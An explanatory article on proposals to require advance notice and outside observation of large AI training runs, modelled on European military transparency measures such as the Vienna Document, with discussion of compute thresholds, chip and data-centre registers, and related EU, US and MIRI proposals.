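# Prior notification and observation of large AI training runs

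## Background: military transparency in Europe and large AI training runs

Prior notification and observation of large AI training runs is the idea that states, or the companies that build AI models, should tell one another before they train an especially powerful model and let outsiders observe some of the work. A training run is the computation that produces or substantially improves an AI model. The idea comes from military practice. Since 1975, European states, the United States and Canada have announced their large military exercises in advance. Over the following decades, they also agreed to invite foreign observers, exchange yearly data on their forces, accept inspections and let one another's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory.

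A confidence- and security-building measure (CSBM) is an agreed step, such as notice of an exercise, that makes military activity more predictable without limiting forces. Older texts and most writing on AI use the term confidence-building measure (CBM). *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) uses a 1983 definition by Johan Jørgen Holst, in which the measures give assurance about other states' announced intentions and about the facts of their military activities and capacities. Notice of an exercise announces an intention, while observers and inspectors let other states check the facts.

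Prior notification and observation are needed because, from across a border, a large military exercise looks much like the first stage of an attack. In both, troops leave their barracks, tanks gather under a single command and supplies move forward. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact both held such exercises regularly during the Cold War. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) now looks after the European transparency measures. Its paper *A new start for the Vienna Document* (2010) traces them to the fear that one alliance would use an exercise to launch a surprise attack.

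There was also the danger that a government would mistake a harmless exercise for an attack and act on the mistake. The Helsinki Final Act's *Document on confidence-building measures and certain aspects of security and disarmament* refers to "misunderstanding or miscalculation of military activities" where states "lack clear and timely information". Advance notice reduces this danger because neighbours are less alarmed by an exercise they have known about for weeks. It also makes a real attack easier to recognise, since an unannounced concentration of troops stands out as a warning. Notice alone does little against a state that uses an announced exercise as cover for an attack, but observers and inspectors have a better chance of detecting this.

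### From Helsinki to Vienna

Thirty-five states signed the Helsinki Final Act on 1 August 1975: the United States, Canada and every European state except Albania. They had negotiated it in the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), the forerunner of the OSCE. Each promised to notify the others 21 days before any manoeuvre of more than 25,000 troops. The Act encouraged but did not require states to announce smaller manoeuvres and invite observers. Under the Act, even the promise of notice rested "upon a voluntary basis", and in the Soviet Union it applied only within 250 kilometres of the European borders. The U.S. Department of State later called the Helsinki measures modest in *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*.

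A follow-up meeting in Madrid, which ended in 1983, required new measures to be militarily significant, politically binding and verifiable, and to cover the whole of Europe as far as the Urals. Negotiations opened in Stockholm in January 1984. Within a week NATO's sixteen members had proposed six concrete measures, while the Soviet Union and its allies preferred general declarations. The two sides spent the first eighteen months arguing about the purpose of the conference. A substantive agreement became possible only in the late summer of 1986, when the Soviet Union indicated it would accept inspections on its own soil. The delegates stopped the conference clock on the evening of 19 September, the last day their mandate allowed, and adopted the text on 22 September.

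The Stockholm Document went much further than Helsinki. The threshold for notice fell to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, if the forces formed a division or at least two brigades or regiments, and the notice period doubled to 42 days. The host had to invite observers from every participating state to activities above 17,000 troops. States also exchanged yearly forecasts of their notifiable activities. They could not hold an activity of more than 40,000 troops unless they had announced it a year ahead, or one of more than 75,000 unless they had forecast it two years ahead. A state that doubted another's compliance could send inspectors, on the ground or in the air, and the host had no right to refuse them.

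Under these rules, states still learned little about each other's forces between exercises. The first Vienna Document, which the CSCE states adopted in 1990, added a yearly exchange of information on the structure of each state's forces and its major weapons, with visits to check it. It also set up a communications network, a yearly meeting to review compliance, and a procedure by which one state could ask another to explain unusual military activity. The participants revised the document in 1992, when they admitted fifteen new states on former Soviet territory and lowered the thresholds for observation. They added further criteria for notice and observation in 1994, and chapters on regional measures and defence planning in 1999.

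The current version of the Vienna Document dates from 30 November 2011. The OSCE announced that a special meeting of its Forum for Security Co-operation had decided that day to reissue the document for the first time in twelve years. Most of the changes were procedural. The most ambitious was a promise to reissue the text at least every five years, but Russia has blocked this since 2016, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025). The thresholds in force are lower than those in the Stockholm Document. The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023) gives the troop threshold for notification as 9,000.

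Voluntary notice of very large military manoeuvres came first. Compulsory inspection followed eleven years later, after the Soviet Union changed its position, and the exchange of data on forces began four years after that. This history is relevant to proposals to adopt all three measures for AI at once, though the same order may not suit AI, because a foreign government could learn little from notice of one training run if it had no idea how many chips the other side owned.

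### The tools and their binding force

| Tool | What states do | Origin | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual data exchange | Report the structure of their forces and their major weapons | Vienna Document 1990 | Political |
| Prior notification | Announce large exercises and troop concentrations weeks ahead | Helsinki 1975 (voluntary); Stockholm 1986 | Political |
| Annual calendar | List the notifiable activities of the coming year | Stockholm 1986 | Political |
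| Observation | Invite other states to watch exercises above a set size | Helsinki 1975 (optional); Stockholm 1986 (mandatory) | Political |
| Inspection | Admit a team that another state sends to check compliance | Stockholm 1986 | Political |
| Consultation on unusual activity | Explain a worrying troop movement on request, and meet if doubts remain | Vienna Document 1990 | Political |
| Observation flights | Let other members' unarmed aircraft photograph their territory | Open Skies Treaty 1992 | Legal |

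"Politically binding" means that governments have promised one another to comply but have not concluded a treaty, so no parliament ratifies the promise. Compliance depends largely on good will and on what *Major instruments of European conventional arms control*, a teaching text, calls "peer pressure" from other participants. In Ioana Puscas's 2024 study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, UNIDIR's specialists in cyber, space, nuclear and biological weapons reported that states come to expect compliance even with voluntary measures, and that they react sternly when one of them suddenly drops a practice of many years.

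The Open Skies Treaty is legally binding. President Eisenhower first proposed mutual overflights to the Soviet Union in 1955, but Moscow rejected the proposal as an attempt to legitimise spying. The United States revived it in 1989, and NATO and Warsaw Pact countries then negotiated the treaty outside the formal CSCE framework, although its preamble ties it to the same commitments to openness. States signed it on 24 March 1992, but it took effect only on 1 January 2002 because, as NTI's *Treaty on Open Skies* sets out, it needed twenty ratifications, including those of the members that had to accept the most flights. In the meantime, the OSCE states revised the Vienna Document twice without ratification. A treaty that took ten years to come into force would be close to useless for a technology that changes within months. Legal status also did not keep the most important members in the treaty,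 as the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021. Russia also stopped carrying out the Vienna Document, which is politically binding, in 2022.

Neither instrument limits how many soldiers or weapons a state may have. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which NATO and Warsaw Pact members signed in November 1990, did limit weapons. It allowed each side at most 20,000 tanks, 20,000 heavy guns, 30,000 other armoured vehicles, 2,000 attack helicopters and 6,800 warplanes, and its members destroyed or converted roughly 52,000 pieces of equipment to meet these limits. The Stockholm rule on activities of more than 40,000 troops comes closer to a limit, because it restrains a state that has not planned ahead, but it restricts only the timing of exercises, not the size of the army.

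The same distinction applies to AI. A duty to announce a large training run is a transparency measure, because the developer may go ahead once it has given notice. A cap on the size of runs, or a pause, would be a limit, closer to those in the CFE Treaty. An argument for one is not automatically an argument for the other, so a government can consistently favour notice and oppose a cap.

### What a training run is

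A modern AI model, such as the kind behind a chatbot, consists of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. Training adjusts these numbers until the model does its task well. In pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage, the developer feeds the model text cut into word fragments called tokens. The model predicts each next token, and a program measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to make similar errors less likely. This process repeats over trillions of tokens.

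After pre-training, developers train the model further, including by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as solving mathematical problems or writing software, and a person, another model or an automatic test scores the attempts. The training procedure then changes the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers can repeat this stage many times on the same pre-trained model, so the start and end of a training run are less clearly defined than those of a military exercise.

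AI training uses specialised chips, mostly graphics processors and similar designs. One chip would need centuries to complete a large run, so developers join thousands into a cluster, a set of chips networked closely enough to work on one task. The network connections matter as much as the chips, because the chips must constantly exchange intermediate results during training. A data centre is the building that houses one or more clusters and supplies their power and cooling.

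Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The total for a run is its training compute. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second, so training compute differs from chip speed as distance differs from speed.

There are two standard ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the model:

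training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about 2 FLOP, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about 4 more. The formula holds for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models send each token through only part of the network, so only the active parameters count.

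The other estimate starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the run achieves. It falls well short of 100 per cent because chips wait for data, for one another and for repairs.

For example, training a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A cluster of 16,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, delivers 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at 40 per cent utilisation. It would finish the training run in about 5.6 million seconds, or 65 days.

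For a notification regime, the formulas differ mainly in who can supply the numbers. Only the developer knows the parameter and token counts, which developers often keep as trade secrets. Outsiders have a better chance of estimating the number and type of chips and how long they ran. They will rarely know the utilisation, but they can assume 100 per cent to calculate an upper limit. The cluster in the example could not have performed more than 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in its 65 days, whatever its owner declared. The hardware formula also works better for reinforcement learning, where much of the computation is used to generate attempts, because the factor of 6 does not account for that computation.

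Regulators usually choose compute as their measure because they can use it before the model exists. A developer must reserve and budget for chips, so it knows the approximate size of a run in advance, but nobody can test a model's abilities before it is trained. Compute is also a single number that can be compared across companies, and the most capable models have tended to use very large amounts of it. It also depends on physical hardware. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) observed in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* that efforts to detect misuse of AI across borders had concentrated on hardware because software spreads easily and escapes monitoring.

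They also thought that hardware controls would probably not be enough to prevent misuse, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips and people can adapt an existing open model cheaply. They pointed out that a model's abilities are often unclear even after training, until testers have probed it. A general who learns that 300 tanks are on the move can say roughly what they could do. It is harder to judge what a model can do from a FLOP count, and the abilities that a given count implies change as methods improve.

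### The first proposals for AI

Shoker, Reddie and colleagues reported on a workshop that OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California had organised, with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had already proposed a confidence-building measure for AI in 2021, an international agreement on incidents with autonomous military systems. The workshop focused on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses. Its participants valued the flexibility of confidence-building measures, since states can start small, change the measures as the technology changes, and join without risking their credibility on a treaty.

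The participants listed crisis hotlines, the sharing of incident reports, and system cards, which are documents that describe a model's intended uses, limits and test results. They also listed content provenance and watermarks (ways of showing where an image or text came from), joint red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, table-top crisis exercises, and the sharing of datasets and evaluations. Notice of training runs was not on the list. Shoker and colleagues mentioned observers at military exercises and the Open Skies Treaty, but only as history. Most of their proposals concern a finished model or a crisis already under way, while prior notification is meant to inform others before either exists. They also noted that armies belong to states but most developers of foundation models are private, so companies would have to carry out many of the measures themselves.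 Any notice of training runs would face the same complication.

For UNIDIR's 2024 study, Puscas drew up ten suggested measures, which delegates from all the UN's regional groups discussed at a workshop in late May 2024 and scored from 1 to 4 for political acceptability and for impact. The measures included national AI strategies, common safety definitions, talks between armed forces, legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, a code of conduct for autonomous weapons and shared practice in testing. A public commitment to write a national strategy scored highest for acceptability, at 3.7. A new UN expert group on confidence-building measures for AI came last, at 2.5 for acceptability and 2.7 for impact. The scores reflect one workshop, but they suggest that governments liked measures they could carry out alone and were wary of new international machinery, which a notification regime would to some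 extent require.

Notice of training runs is missing from this study too, although the study contains a close precedent. In a survey of other fields, Puscas lists measures that a UN expert group recommended for outer space in 2013, including notice of planned spacecraft launches and invitations to foreign observers to visit launch sites. A launch, like a large training run, is a costly, planned event that a private company may carry out. Puscas leaves open the purpose of AI measures in general, asking "Build confidence about what exactly?" In 1975 the fear was of invasion. For a training run, it might be of a rival's sudden military advantage or of an accident with a dangerous model, and each would require different information in the notice.

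Separate work proposes extending the Vienna Document to military uses of AI. Miotto thinks a formal update is unlikely while Russia's war against Ukraine continues, and suggests that states inside and outside the OSCE voluntarily adopt measures from the document. They could exchange information on defence plans and budgets that involve AI, explain incidents such as a drone straying over a border, and demonstrate new weapon systems that contain AI. Miotto favours focusing on hardware over software because a neighbouring state cares more about why a drone has appeared at the border than about how well its navigation program works, and because states will not open their software to rivals. Miotto recommends little from the document's chapter on observing military activities because states would probably find such observation too sensitive and intrusive.

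These proposals deal with AI inside the weapons that the Vienna Document already covers, such as tanks, armoured vehicles and combat aircraft. A company that trains a general-purpose model in a civilian data centre would not have to report anything under them, even if the model later proved more militarily useful than any of those weapons.

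## The annual data exchange: declaring chips and data centres

European states exchange data on their armed forces once a year, when their officials meet in Vienna in mid-December, according to the OSCE's *Ensuring military transparency*. The data are due by 15 December and describe the forces as of the following 1 January.

The rules for this exchange have changed little since the OSCE's *Vienna Document 1999 of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1999). Each state sets out the command structure of its land forces down to the brigade or regiment. For every formation and combat unit, it gives the name, the superior headquarters, the coordinates of its headquarters, the authorised peacetime strength and whether the unit is active. It also lists the unit's weapons by type: tanks, helicopters, armoured combat vehicles, armoured vehicles that carry anti-tank missile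 launchers, artillery of 100 millimetres and above, and bridge-laying vehicles. States report their air forces down to the wing or air regiment, giving the base, the personnel and the number of combat aircraft and helicopters. A state without armed forces must report that it has none, so that others don't take a missing report to mean the same thing.

Some of the data cover future plans. States list the major weapons they plan to deploy in the coming year, say whether these will replace older ones, and name the receiving units where they can. They also report any plan to add more than 1,000 troops to an active combat unit for longer than 21 days. If such a plan arises after December, the state must tell the others at least 42 days before the increase. States send a separate report on defence planning within three months after each military budget is approved. It covers policy, procurement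 and the previous year's spending, and includes estimates for up to five years ahead. Other states have two months to send questions about it.

All later checks start from these figures. The number of units a state declares determines how many evaluation visits it must accept each year. On these visits, foreign officers compare a unit with its entry. Suppose a state has declared a brigade with 40 tanks near a certain town. Visitors who count 70 there have found a discrepancy, and so has an analyst who sees tanks in a satellite photograph of a place with no declared unit. These checks are possible because states report figures for each unit. If a state declared only a national total of 600 tanks, visitors could not check it by counting the tanks at one base.

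The exchange has large gaps. It covers Europe and Central Asia, so it leaves out forces based in the United States and Canada. It also leaves out Russian forces east of the Urals, as Shakirov (2019) explains in *The Future of the Vienna Document*. The list of weapons contains no warships, nuclear weapons or air-defence missiles, and states can choose whether to provide information on paramilitary forces. Shakirov, writing for the PIR Center, a Russian think tank, wanted Russia to propose adding naval forces and troops that rotate through another country.

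### The fields of an AI register

The AI counterpart would be a yearly declaration of every data centre above a set size. Most of the fields in the military data exchange have a fairly close equivalent for data centres.

| Field | Nearest military field | Who holds the data | What a rival would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator and owner | Unit's name and superior headquarters | Cloud provider or developer; company registers | Who finances a site and which developers depend on it |
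| Location | Coordinates of the headquarters | Operator, utility, planning authority | Little about a very large site; a possible target if the site is small or discreet |
| Power capacity | Authorised personnel strength | Utility, operator | An upper limit on the number of chips |
| Number and type of chips | Number of each type of weapon | Chip seller, server maker, operator | The largest training run the site could perform |
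| Network speed between chips | Command structure | Operator, network supplier | Whether the chips can work on one model together; some design know-how |
| Main use | Active or non-active status | Developer or other tenant; partly the cloud provider | How much capacity goes to new models and how much to serving customers |
| Planned expansion | Planned deployments | Operator; chip seller (orders); utility (grid connections) | When a much larger model becomes possible |

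The number and type of chips matter most, because anyone can use them to calculate the maximum training compute. An Nvidia H100 performs up to 990 trillion FLOP per second in the common 16-bit number format. A site with 100,000 of them could perform at most about 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. The same chips run roughly twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so a register would have to specify which format states use to calculate compute. The number and type of chips are also the most commercially sensitive information, since a competitor could use them to estimate a developer's costs and the size of its next model.

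Power capacity is a less precise measure than the number of chips, but it is easier to confirm. One H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling and other equipment. If an operator declares that many chips at a site with a 30-megawatt supply, one of the figures is wrong. The check works because the figures come from different companies. The operator counts the chips, the utility measures the electricity and the manufacturer knows what it sold. An operator that wanted to hide half its chips would also have to account for the utility's and manufacturer's records. The comparison becomes less accurate as new chips do more work per watt, which is one reason to ask for the type of chip as well as the number.

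Network speed distinguishes a cluster that can train one large model from a building full of unrelated machines. Main use is the least reliable field in the declaration. An operator can move chips from answering customers' questions to training a new model by changing the software, whereas a tank battalion cannot become an air wing overnight. A cloud provider may also know that a tenant has rented 20,000 chips without knowing what they are computing. A declaration of use is therefore closer to a statement of intent than to an inventory, and neither the electricity utility nor the chip seller could confirm it.

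### Energy laws that already collect some of this

The European Union already requires annual declarations of data centres, though its aim is to save energy. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation, operators must report every data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the European data-centre industry association EUDCA, gives 15 May as the yearly deadline for the previous calendar year's data. The first reports were due in September 2024. According to the law firm CMS's *Specification of the European publication obligations for data centres*, each entry includes the site's name, location, owner or operator, and type. Operators also report figures on energy, computing equipment and data traffic. None of these items distinguishes AI chips from ordinary servers.

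The European duty applies to quite small sites, since its threshold of 500 kilowatts would power about 700 H100s at 700 watts each. The EU is now basing further rules on the same data. On 21 September 2026 the European Commission published a rating scheme for data centres above the same threshold. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reported that the European Parliament and the Council had two months to scrutinise the scheme and that the first labels should appear in 2027. *EU publishes data-centre rating rules and opens consultation on minimum standards* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported that a consultation on minimum performance standards runs until 14 December 2026 and that the Commission plans to propose legislation in the second quarter of 2027. The standards concern energy and water, so they would not add a chip count.

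In the United States, a similar duty exists only as a proposal. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, is a package of bills presented in July 2026. Its data-centre bill, the U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), would cover sites with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more, whether or not they run AI. Operators would file estimates at least 180 days before a site opens and then report by 31 December each year. They would give monthly water and electricity use, peak demand, long-term power contracts, on-site generation, backup power and the building's required distance from its neighbours. The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency would publish the reports.

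No field in the bill covers the chips, the network or the work the site does. The threshold is also high for this purpose, since a developer could train a model the size of the earlier example, with 400 billion parameters, at a site too small for the bill to cover. A supply of 25 megawatts could power 35,000 H100s if they used all of it. Half that number is more realistic because cooling and other equipment also need power, and that many could train the model in about two months.

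The bill also exempts data centres that only the federal government owns and uses, including those of the intelligence agencies. The White House budget office would write separate rules for reporting on these to Congress, with exemptions for national security. Under the Vienna Document, by contrast, states declare only military assets. A foreign government reading the American reports would learn about commercial sites but nothing certain about the government sites that worried it most.

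Other parts of the bill would be useful in a chip register. States, or the two federal agencies together, could ask utilities and water authorities for the same information, and confidentiality clauses that blocked the required disclosures would be void. Fines would reach $50,000 a day for negligence and $100,000 a day for knowing violations. According to Warner's summary, the two federal agencies could impose them, but King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, found that the bill names no federal enforcer. A separate tax provision shows how hard it is to define a site's main use. It defines an AI data centre as one where AI accounts for at least 20 per cent of use, but the firm pointed out that the bill gives no method for calculating the percentage. The result would depend on whether use was measured by floor space, electricity or chip-hours.

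Another bill in the package, on AI model security, would have the federal standards institute keep a public register of frontier models. Developers would also have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model at least 21 days before release. The register would resemble the technical data that European states exchange once for each type of weapon, except that it would list models only when they are about to be released. A developer could train a model and use it internally for months before it appeared in the register.

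The data-centre bill went to the Senate Finance Committee, and King & Spalding thought it unlikely to pass before the current Congress ends. Senator Richard Durbin introduced a bill in March 2026 that comes closer to the data exchange on planned expansion. According to PolicyRisk's *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026*, it would require sites of 25 megawatts or more to report yearly, with projections for the next five years. But the states would pass only anonymised totals to the federal government, which would make it impossible to check an individual site against its entry. The US Commerce Department proposed a rule in 2024 that would have required reports on large computing clusters themselves.

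### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with a full chip register, written as fifteen articles with commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, each with a veto, and a technical body would run the daily work.

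The register would cover any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips would count as one set if they are in the same place, if links of more than 25 gigabits per second connect them, or if they work on a task together. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would qualify. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to find all its clusters above the threshold, move them into declared facilities and submit a list of them. The list would give the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. States would update it at least every 90 days. Companies could keep their chips, and a large data centre could stay where it was, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a shared site and use it remotely.

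Every movement of chips would need 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would remain on record until inspectors certified their destruction, because an owner might repair them. Inspectors would monitor new chips from the factory, starting with the memory and processor components, until the chips were installed in a declared cluster. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Sales to states outside the treaty would normally be refused, and the leading states could cap total production.

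Scher and colleagues chose 16 to match their limits on training. Developers could train freely below 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to report the run beforehand, open their code and data to the technical body, use only approved methods and obtain written permission from American and Chinese inspectors. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and the limit for further training of existing models would be 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10²² FLOP in a week, so the owner of an undeclared cluster could break the reporting rule fairly easily, but reaching the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would take two years.

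These limits would stop frontier development. The example run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP is 36 times the limit, and by the drafters' count between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, place declared sites under permanent monitoring and allow members to act against states that broke the rules, with military strikes as a last resort. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the treaty's purpose as reducing the risk of human extinction. The drafters concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

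A transparency regime only has to give other states a fair picture of who can train what, and it can tolerate some error. Scher and colleagues consider clusters of 100,000 chips easy to find and those of 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be hard to find. Their timetable reflects this difficulty, since the treaty text allows 120 days for every cluster but the implementation plan allows two years for those between 16 and 100 chips. Most of the world's AI chips are in a small number of large sites, so a register that began at 10,000 H100-equivalents would cover much of the capacity and spare governments the search for small clusters.

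An appendix to the draft, on how states might work up to the treaty, describes something close to such a regime. The United States and China would first make limited declarations about chips. They would then exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, covering each system's purpose, abilities and hardware, and the location and capacity of data centres. The reports would exclude the models themselves and their algorithms. Scher and colleagues present the sequence as hypothetical, but this early stage does not depend on the later ones, so a government that rejected a halt could still find the reports worthwhile.

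### Rented, new, old and smuggled chips

A company in one country can rent chips in another over the internet. If each state declared only the data centres on its own soil, the rented capacity would appear under the host country, and the state whose company was training the model could truthfully report nothing. The Vienna Document requires each state to report its own forces anywhere in the zone, including those stationed abroad, though Shakirov's proposal on rotating troops shows that temporary presence still causes disputes. For chips, the host could declare the hardware and the developer's government could declare large rentals abroad, so that the two entries could be checked against each other. Cloud providers would then have to identify customers who rent above a certain amount, including those who hide behind subsidiaries. MIRI's draft lets outsiders rent chips in member states because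 inspectors would monitor what the chips do, which a register alone would not make possible.

Data centres also change faster than armies. If a country's stock of chips doubles every year, an annual declaration will show only half the true number by the time the next one is due. With updates every 90 days, the stock would grow by about 19 per cent between declarations. The existing and proposed energy reports would contain even older data. Under Warner's bill, a report due in December 2028 would cover 2027, so its figures for January would be almost two years old. The Vienna Document combines an annual baseline with extra notice of significant changes, and a chip register could do the same by requiring an update whenever a site grew by, for example, a quarter.

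Monitoring new sales would miss chips that companies bought before the first declaration. Scher and colleagues would reconstruct this existing stock from several years of sales records at chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and at server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Foreign inspectors could check samples of the records. Scher and colleagues reject the argument that new production will soon make old chips irrelevant, because the danger they fear depends on the absolute number of hidden chips. By their figures, 10,000 H100s could reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day. The same omission is less serious for a transparency regime, because if a country has two million chips, missing 10,000 of them changes the estimate of its capacity by half a per cent.

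Smuggling could distort the count much more. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China despite American export controls. That range is too wide for an exact correction, but even 100,000 chips, gathered in a single cluster, could train the 400-billion-parameter model in under two weeks. Sales records would place the chips in the first buyer's country, where an inspector would find them missing, but would not show where they went. Smuggled chips scattered in small lots are less of a concern because they cannot easily train a large model together, and gathering them into a large cluster would require a power supply that other states may see from above.

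A state also has a reason to leave out smuggled chips, even if it means to be honest about everything else. By declaring them, it would admit that its companies had evaded another country's export controls and help that country find the suppliers. States could reduce this problem by declaring the number and type of chips at each site without their origin or serial numbers. The United States would then have to accept a register that showed how many restricted chips China had but was of little use in stopping the smuggling.

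## The threshold: which training runs would count

A duty to announce large exercises needs a rule for what counts as large. The Vienna Document sets several thresholds, and an exercise that reaches any one of them must be announced. The figures below come from the 1999 text, as reproduced by the digital archive CVCE (2005). The main figures are the same in the 2011 version, which Shakirov summarises.

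| Measure | Notice | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Troops, including support troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Artillery pieces of 100 millimetres and above | 250 | 250 |
| Troops in a landing by sea, helicopter or parachute | 3,000 | 3,500 |

The Stockholm Document's condition on divisions and brigades still applies to notice of ordinary land exercises. The equipment figures prevent a state from avoiding notice by massing armour with few soldiers. The two levels also match the burden to the size of the exercise, since a state with 10,000 troops in the field only has to send a notice, while one with 14,000 has to receive foreign officers.

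### Single command and exercises without warning

The thresholds apply to forces in "the same exercise activity conducted under a single operational command". Without this condition, a large country would have to add up all the unrelated exercises it held in the same week. But a state can also use the condition to avoid giving notice. It can divide an exercise of 40,000 troops into five parts of 8,000, each with its own commander, and claim that it has nothing to announce. A notice must explain how an exercise relates to other notifiable activities, but this doesn't help when every part is below the threshold.

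Exercises that begin without warning to the troops, usually called snap exercises, are also exempt from advance notice. Commanders use them to test readiness, and a notice sent 42 days earlier would defeat that purpose by alerting the troops. The state may therefore wait until the troops start to move before it tells the other states, however many troops are involved. It need not invite observers unless the activity lasts more than 72 hours.

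Russia brought back large snap exercises in 2013. According to NATO (2017), Russia's chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, had counted 24 of them by November 2017, and some reportedly involved about 150,000 troops. NATO also accuses Russia of using one to mask troop movements at the start of the Ukraine crisis in 2014. The exemption removes advance warning of the kind of activity that most resembles preparation for an attack.

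### The dispute over Zapad

Russia and Belarus hold an exercise called Zapad every four years. In 2017 Russia announced that 12,700 troops would take part, 300 fewer than the observation threshold. Foreign analysts whom NATO cited put the true number at 60,000 to 70,000. Giles (2018), in *Russia Hit Multiple Targets with Zapad-2017*, preferred lower estimates, including one of about 48,000, with some 23,000 in the areas officially reserved for the exercise, and one of 45,000 by the American analyst Michael Kofman. Senior NATO figures had spoken of 100,000 before the exercise, but Giles found no visible evidence for that number.

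The estimates differ so much partly because outsiders could not tell which of the many activities across Russia belonged to Zapad. Giles warned that counting all of them would be like counting several small, unrelated NATO exercises as one enormous exercise. Still, every estimate is well above 13,000, and so is the figure for the official areas alone.

NATO's comparison of ten years of exercises is stronger evidence of deliberate splitting than any single estimate. Russia announced 100,000 troops for its 2014 exercise in the east and 95,000 for its 2015 exercise in the centre, areas that NATO treats as outside the Vienna Document's zone. It announced 12,500 for its 2016 exercise in the south, which is inside the zone. Afterwards the Russian news agency TASS reported more than 120,000 military and civilian participants, according to Watson (2020), in *Strengthening Conventional Arms Control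 in Europe*.

In *On the “Zapad-2021” joint strategic exercise* (Gavrilov, 2021), the head of Russia's delegation told the other OSCE states that up to 200,000 personnel would take part, but that only 6,400 of those on Russian territory fell under the Vienna Document. He also listed 290 tanks and 240 artillery pieces, both ten below their thresholds for observation.

The United States Mission to the OSCE's *AOB Statement on Russian ZAPAD-21* (2021) asked how Russia interpreted "single operational command" and why it had not announced the exercise by November 2019, since states must give notice of activities above 40,000 troops in the second year before they take place. Russia maintained that it had complied in full. Yet the Delegation of the Russian Federation's *On the outcome of the “Zapad-2021” exercise in September 2021* (2021) describes one exercise with a single scenario, directed by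 the Russian and Belarusian chiefs of staff. According to the American statement in the OSCE's *Special Meeting of the Forum for Security Co-operation* (2021), Russia refused to explain its figure and told the Americans to read the document.

Opinions differ on whether this broke the rules or only exploited them. Shakirov (2019) argued in *Vienna Document Update Awaiting Better Days* that Russia kept to the letter of the document and that Western officials therefore tended to speak of loopholes. That defence is harder to make for the Zapad 2021 exercise. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Exercise Zapad 2017 Versus Zapad 2021* quotes Gerasimov as saying that 20,000 troops took part at the Mulino training ground alone. If they served under one command, Russia had to invite the other states to observe.

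States can also exaggerate. After the Zapad 2025 exercise, President Putin spoke of 100,000 participants, but Lithuania's State Security Department counted 30,000 at most and thought the higher figure was meant to deter. Belarus had halved its part of the exercise from around 13,000 troops. Chatham House's *Zapad 2025* (2025) reported that this freed Belarus from the duty to invite Western observers, but that it invited every Vienna Document state anyway, including Ukraine. An AI company could have similarly mixed motives, wanting to impress investors with the size of a training run but also to keep it below a legal threshold.

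### Attempts to lower the military thresholds

Many states wanted to lower the thresholds long before Zapad 2021. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012) reported on a draft resolution to lower them. The resolution's supporters thought the existing figures were outdated in an age of small specialised units and drones. France later proposed lower thresholds for notice, with the support of every EU member. In 2019, a joint proposal by 34 states would have lowered the thresholds for both notice and observation and given other states more information about snap exercises.

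Russia refused to negotiate on the joint proposal. It argued that the Vienna Document could not be modernised until NATO gave up its policy of containment and restored normal relations. Since changes need consensus, the threshold of 9,000 troops is the same in 2026 as in 1999.

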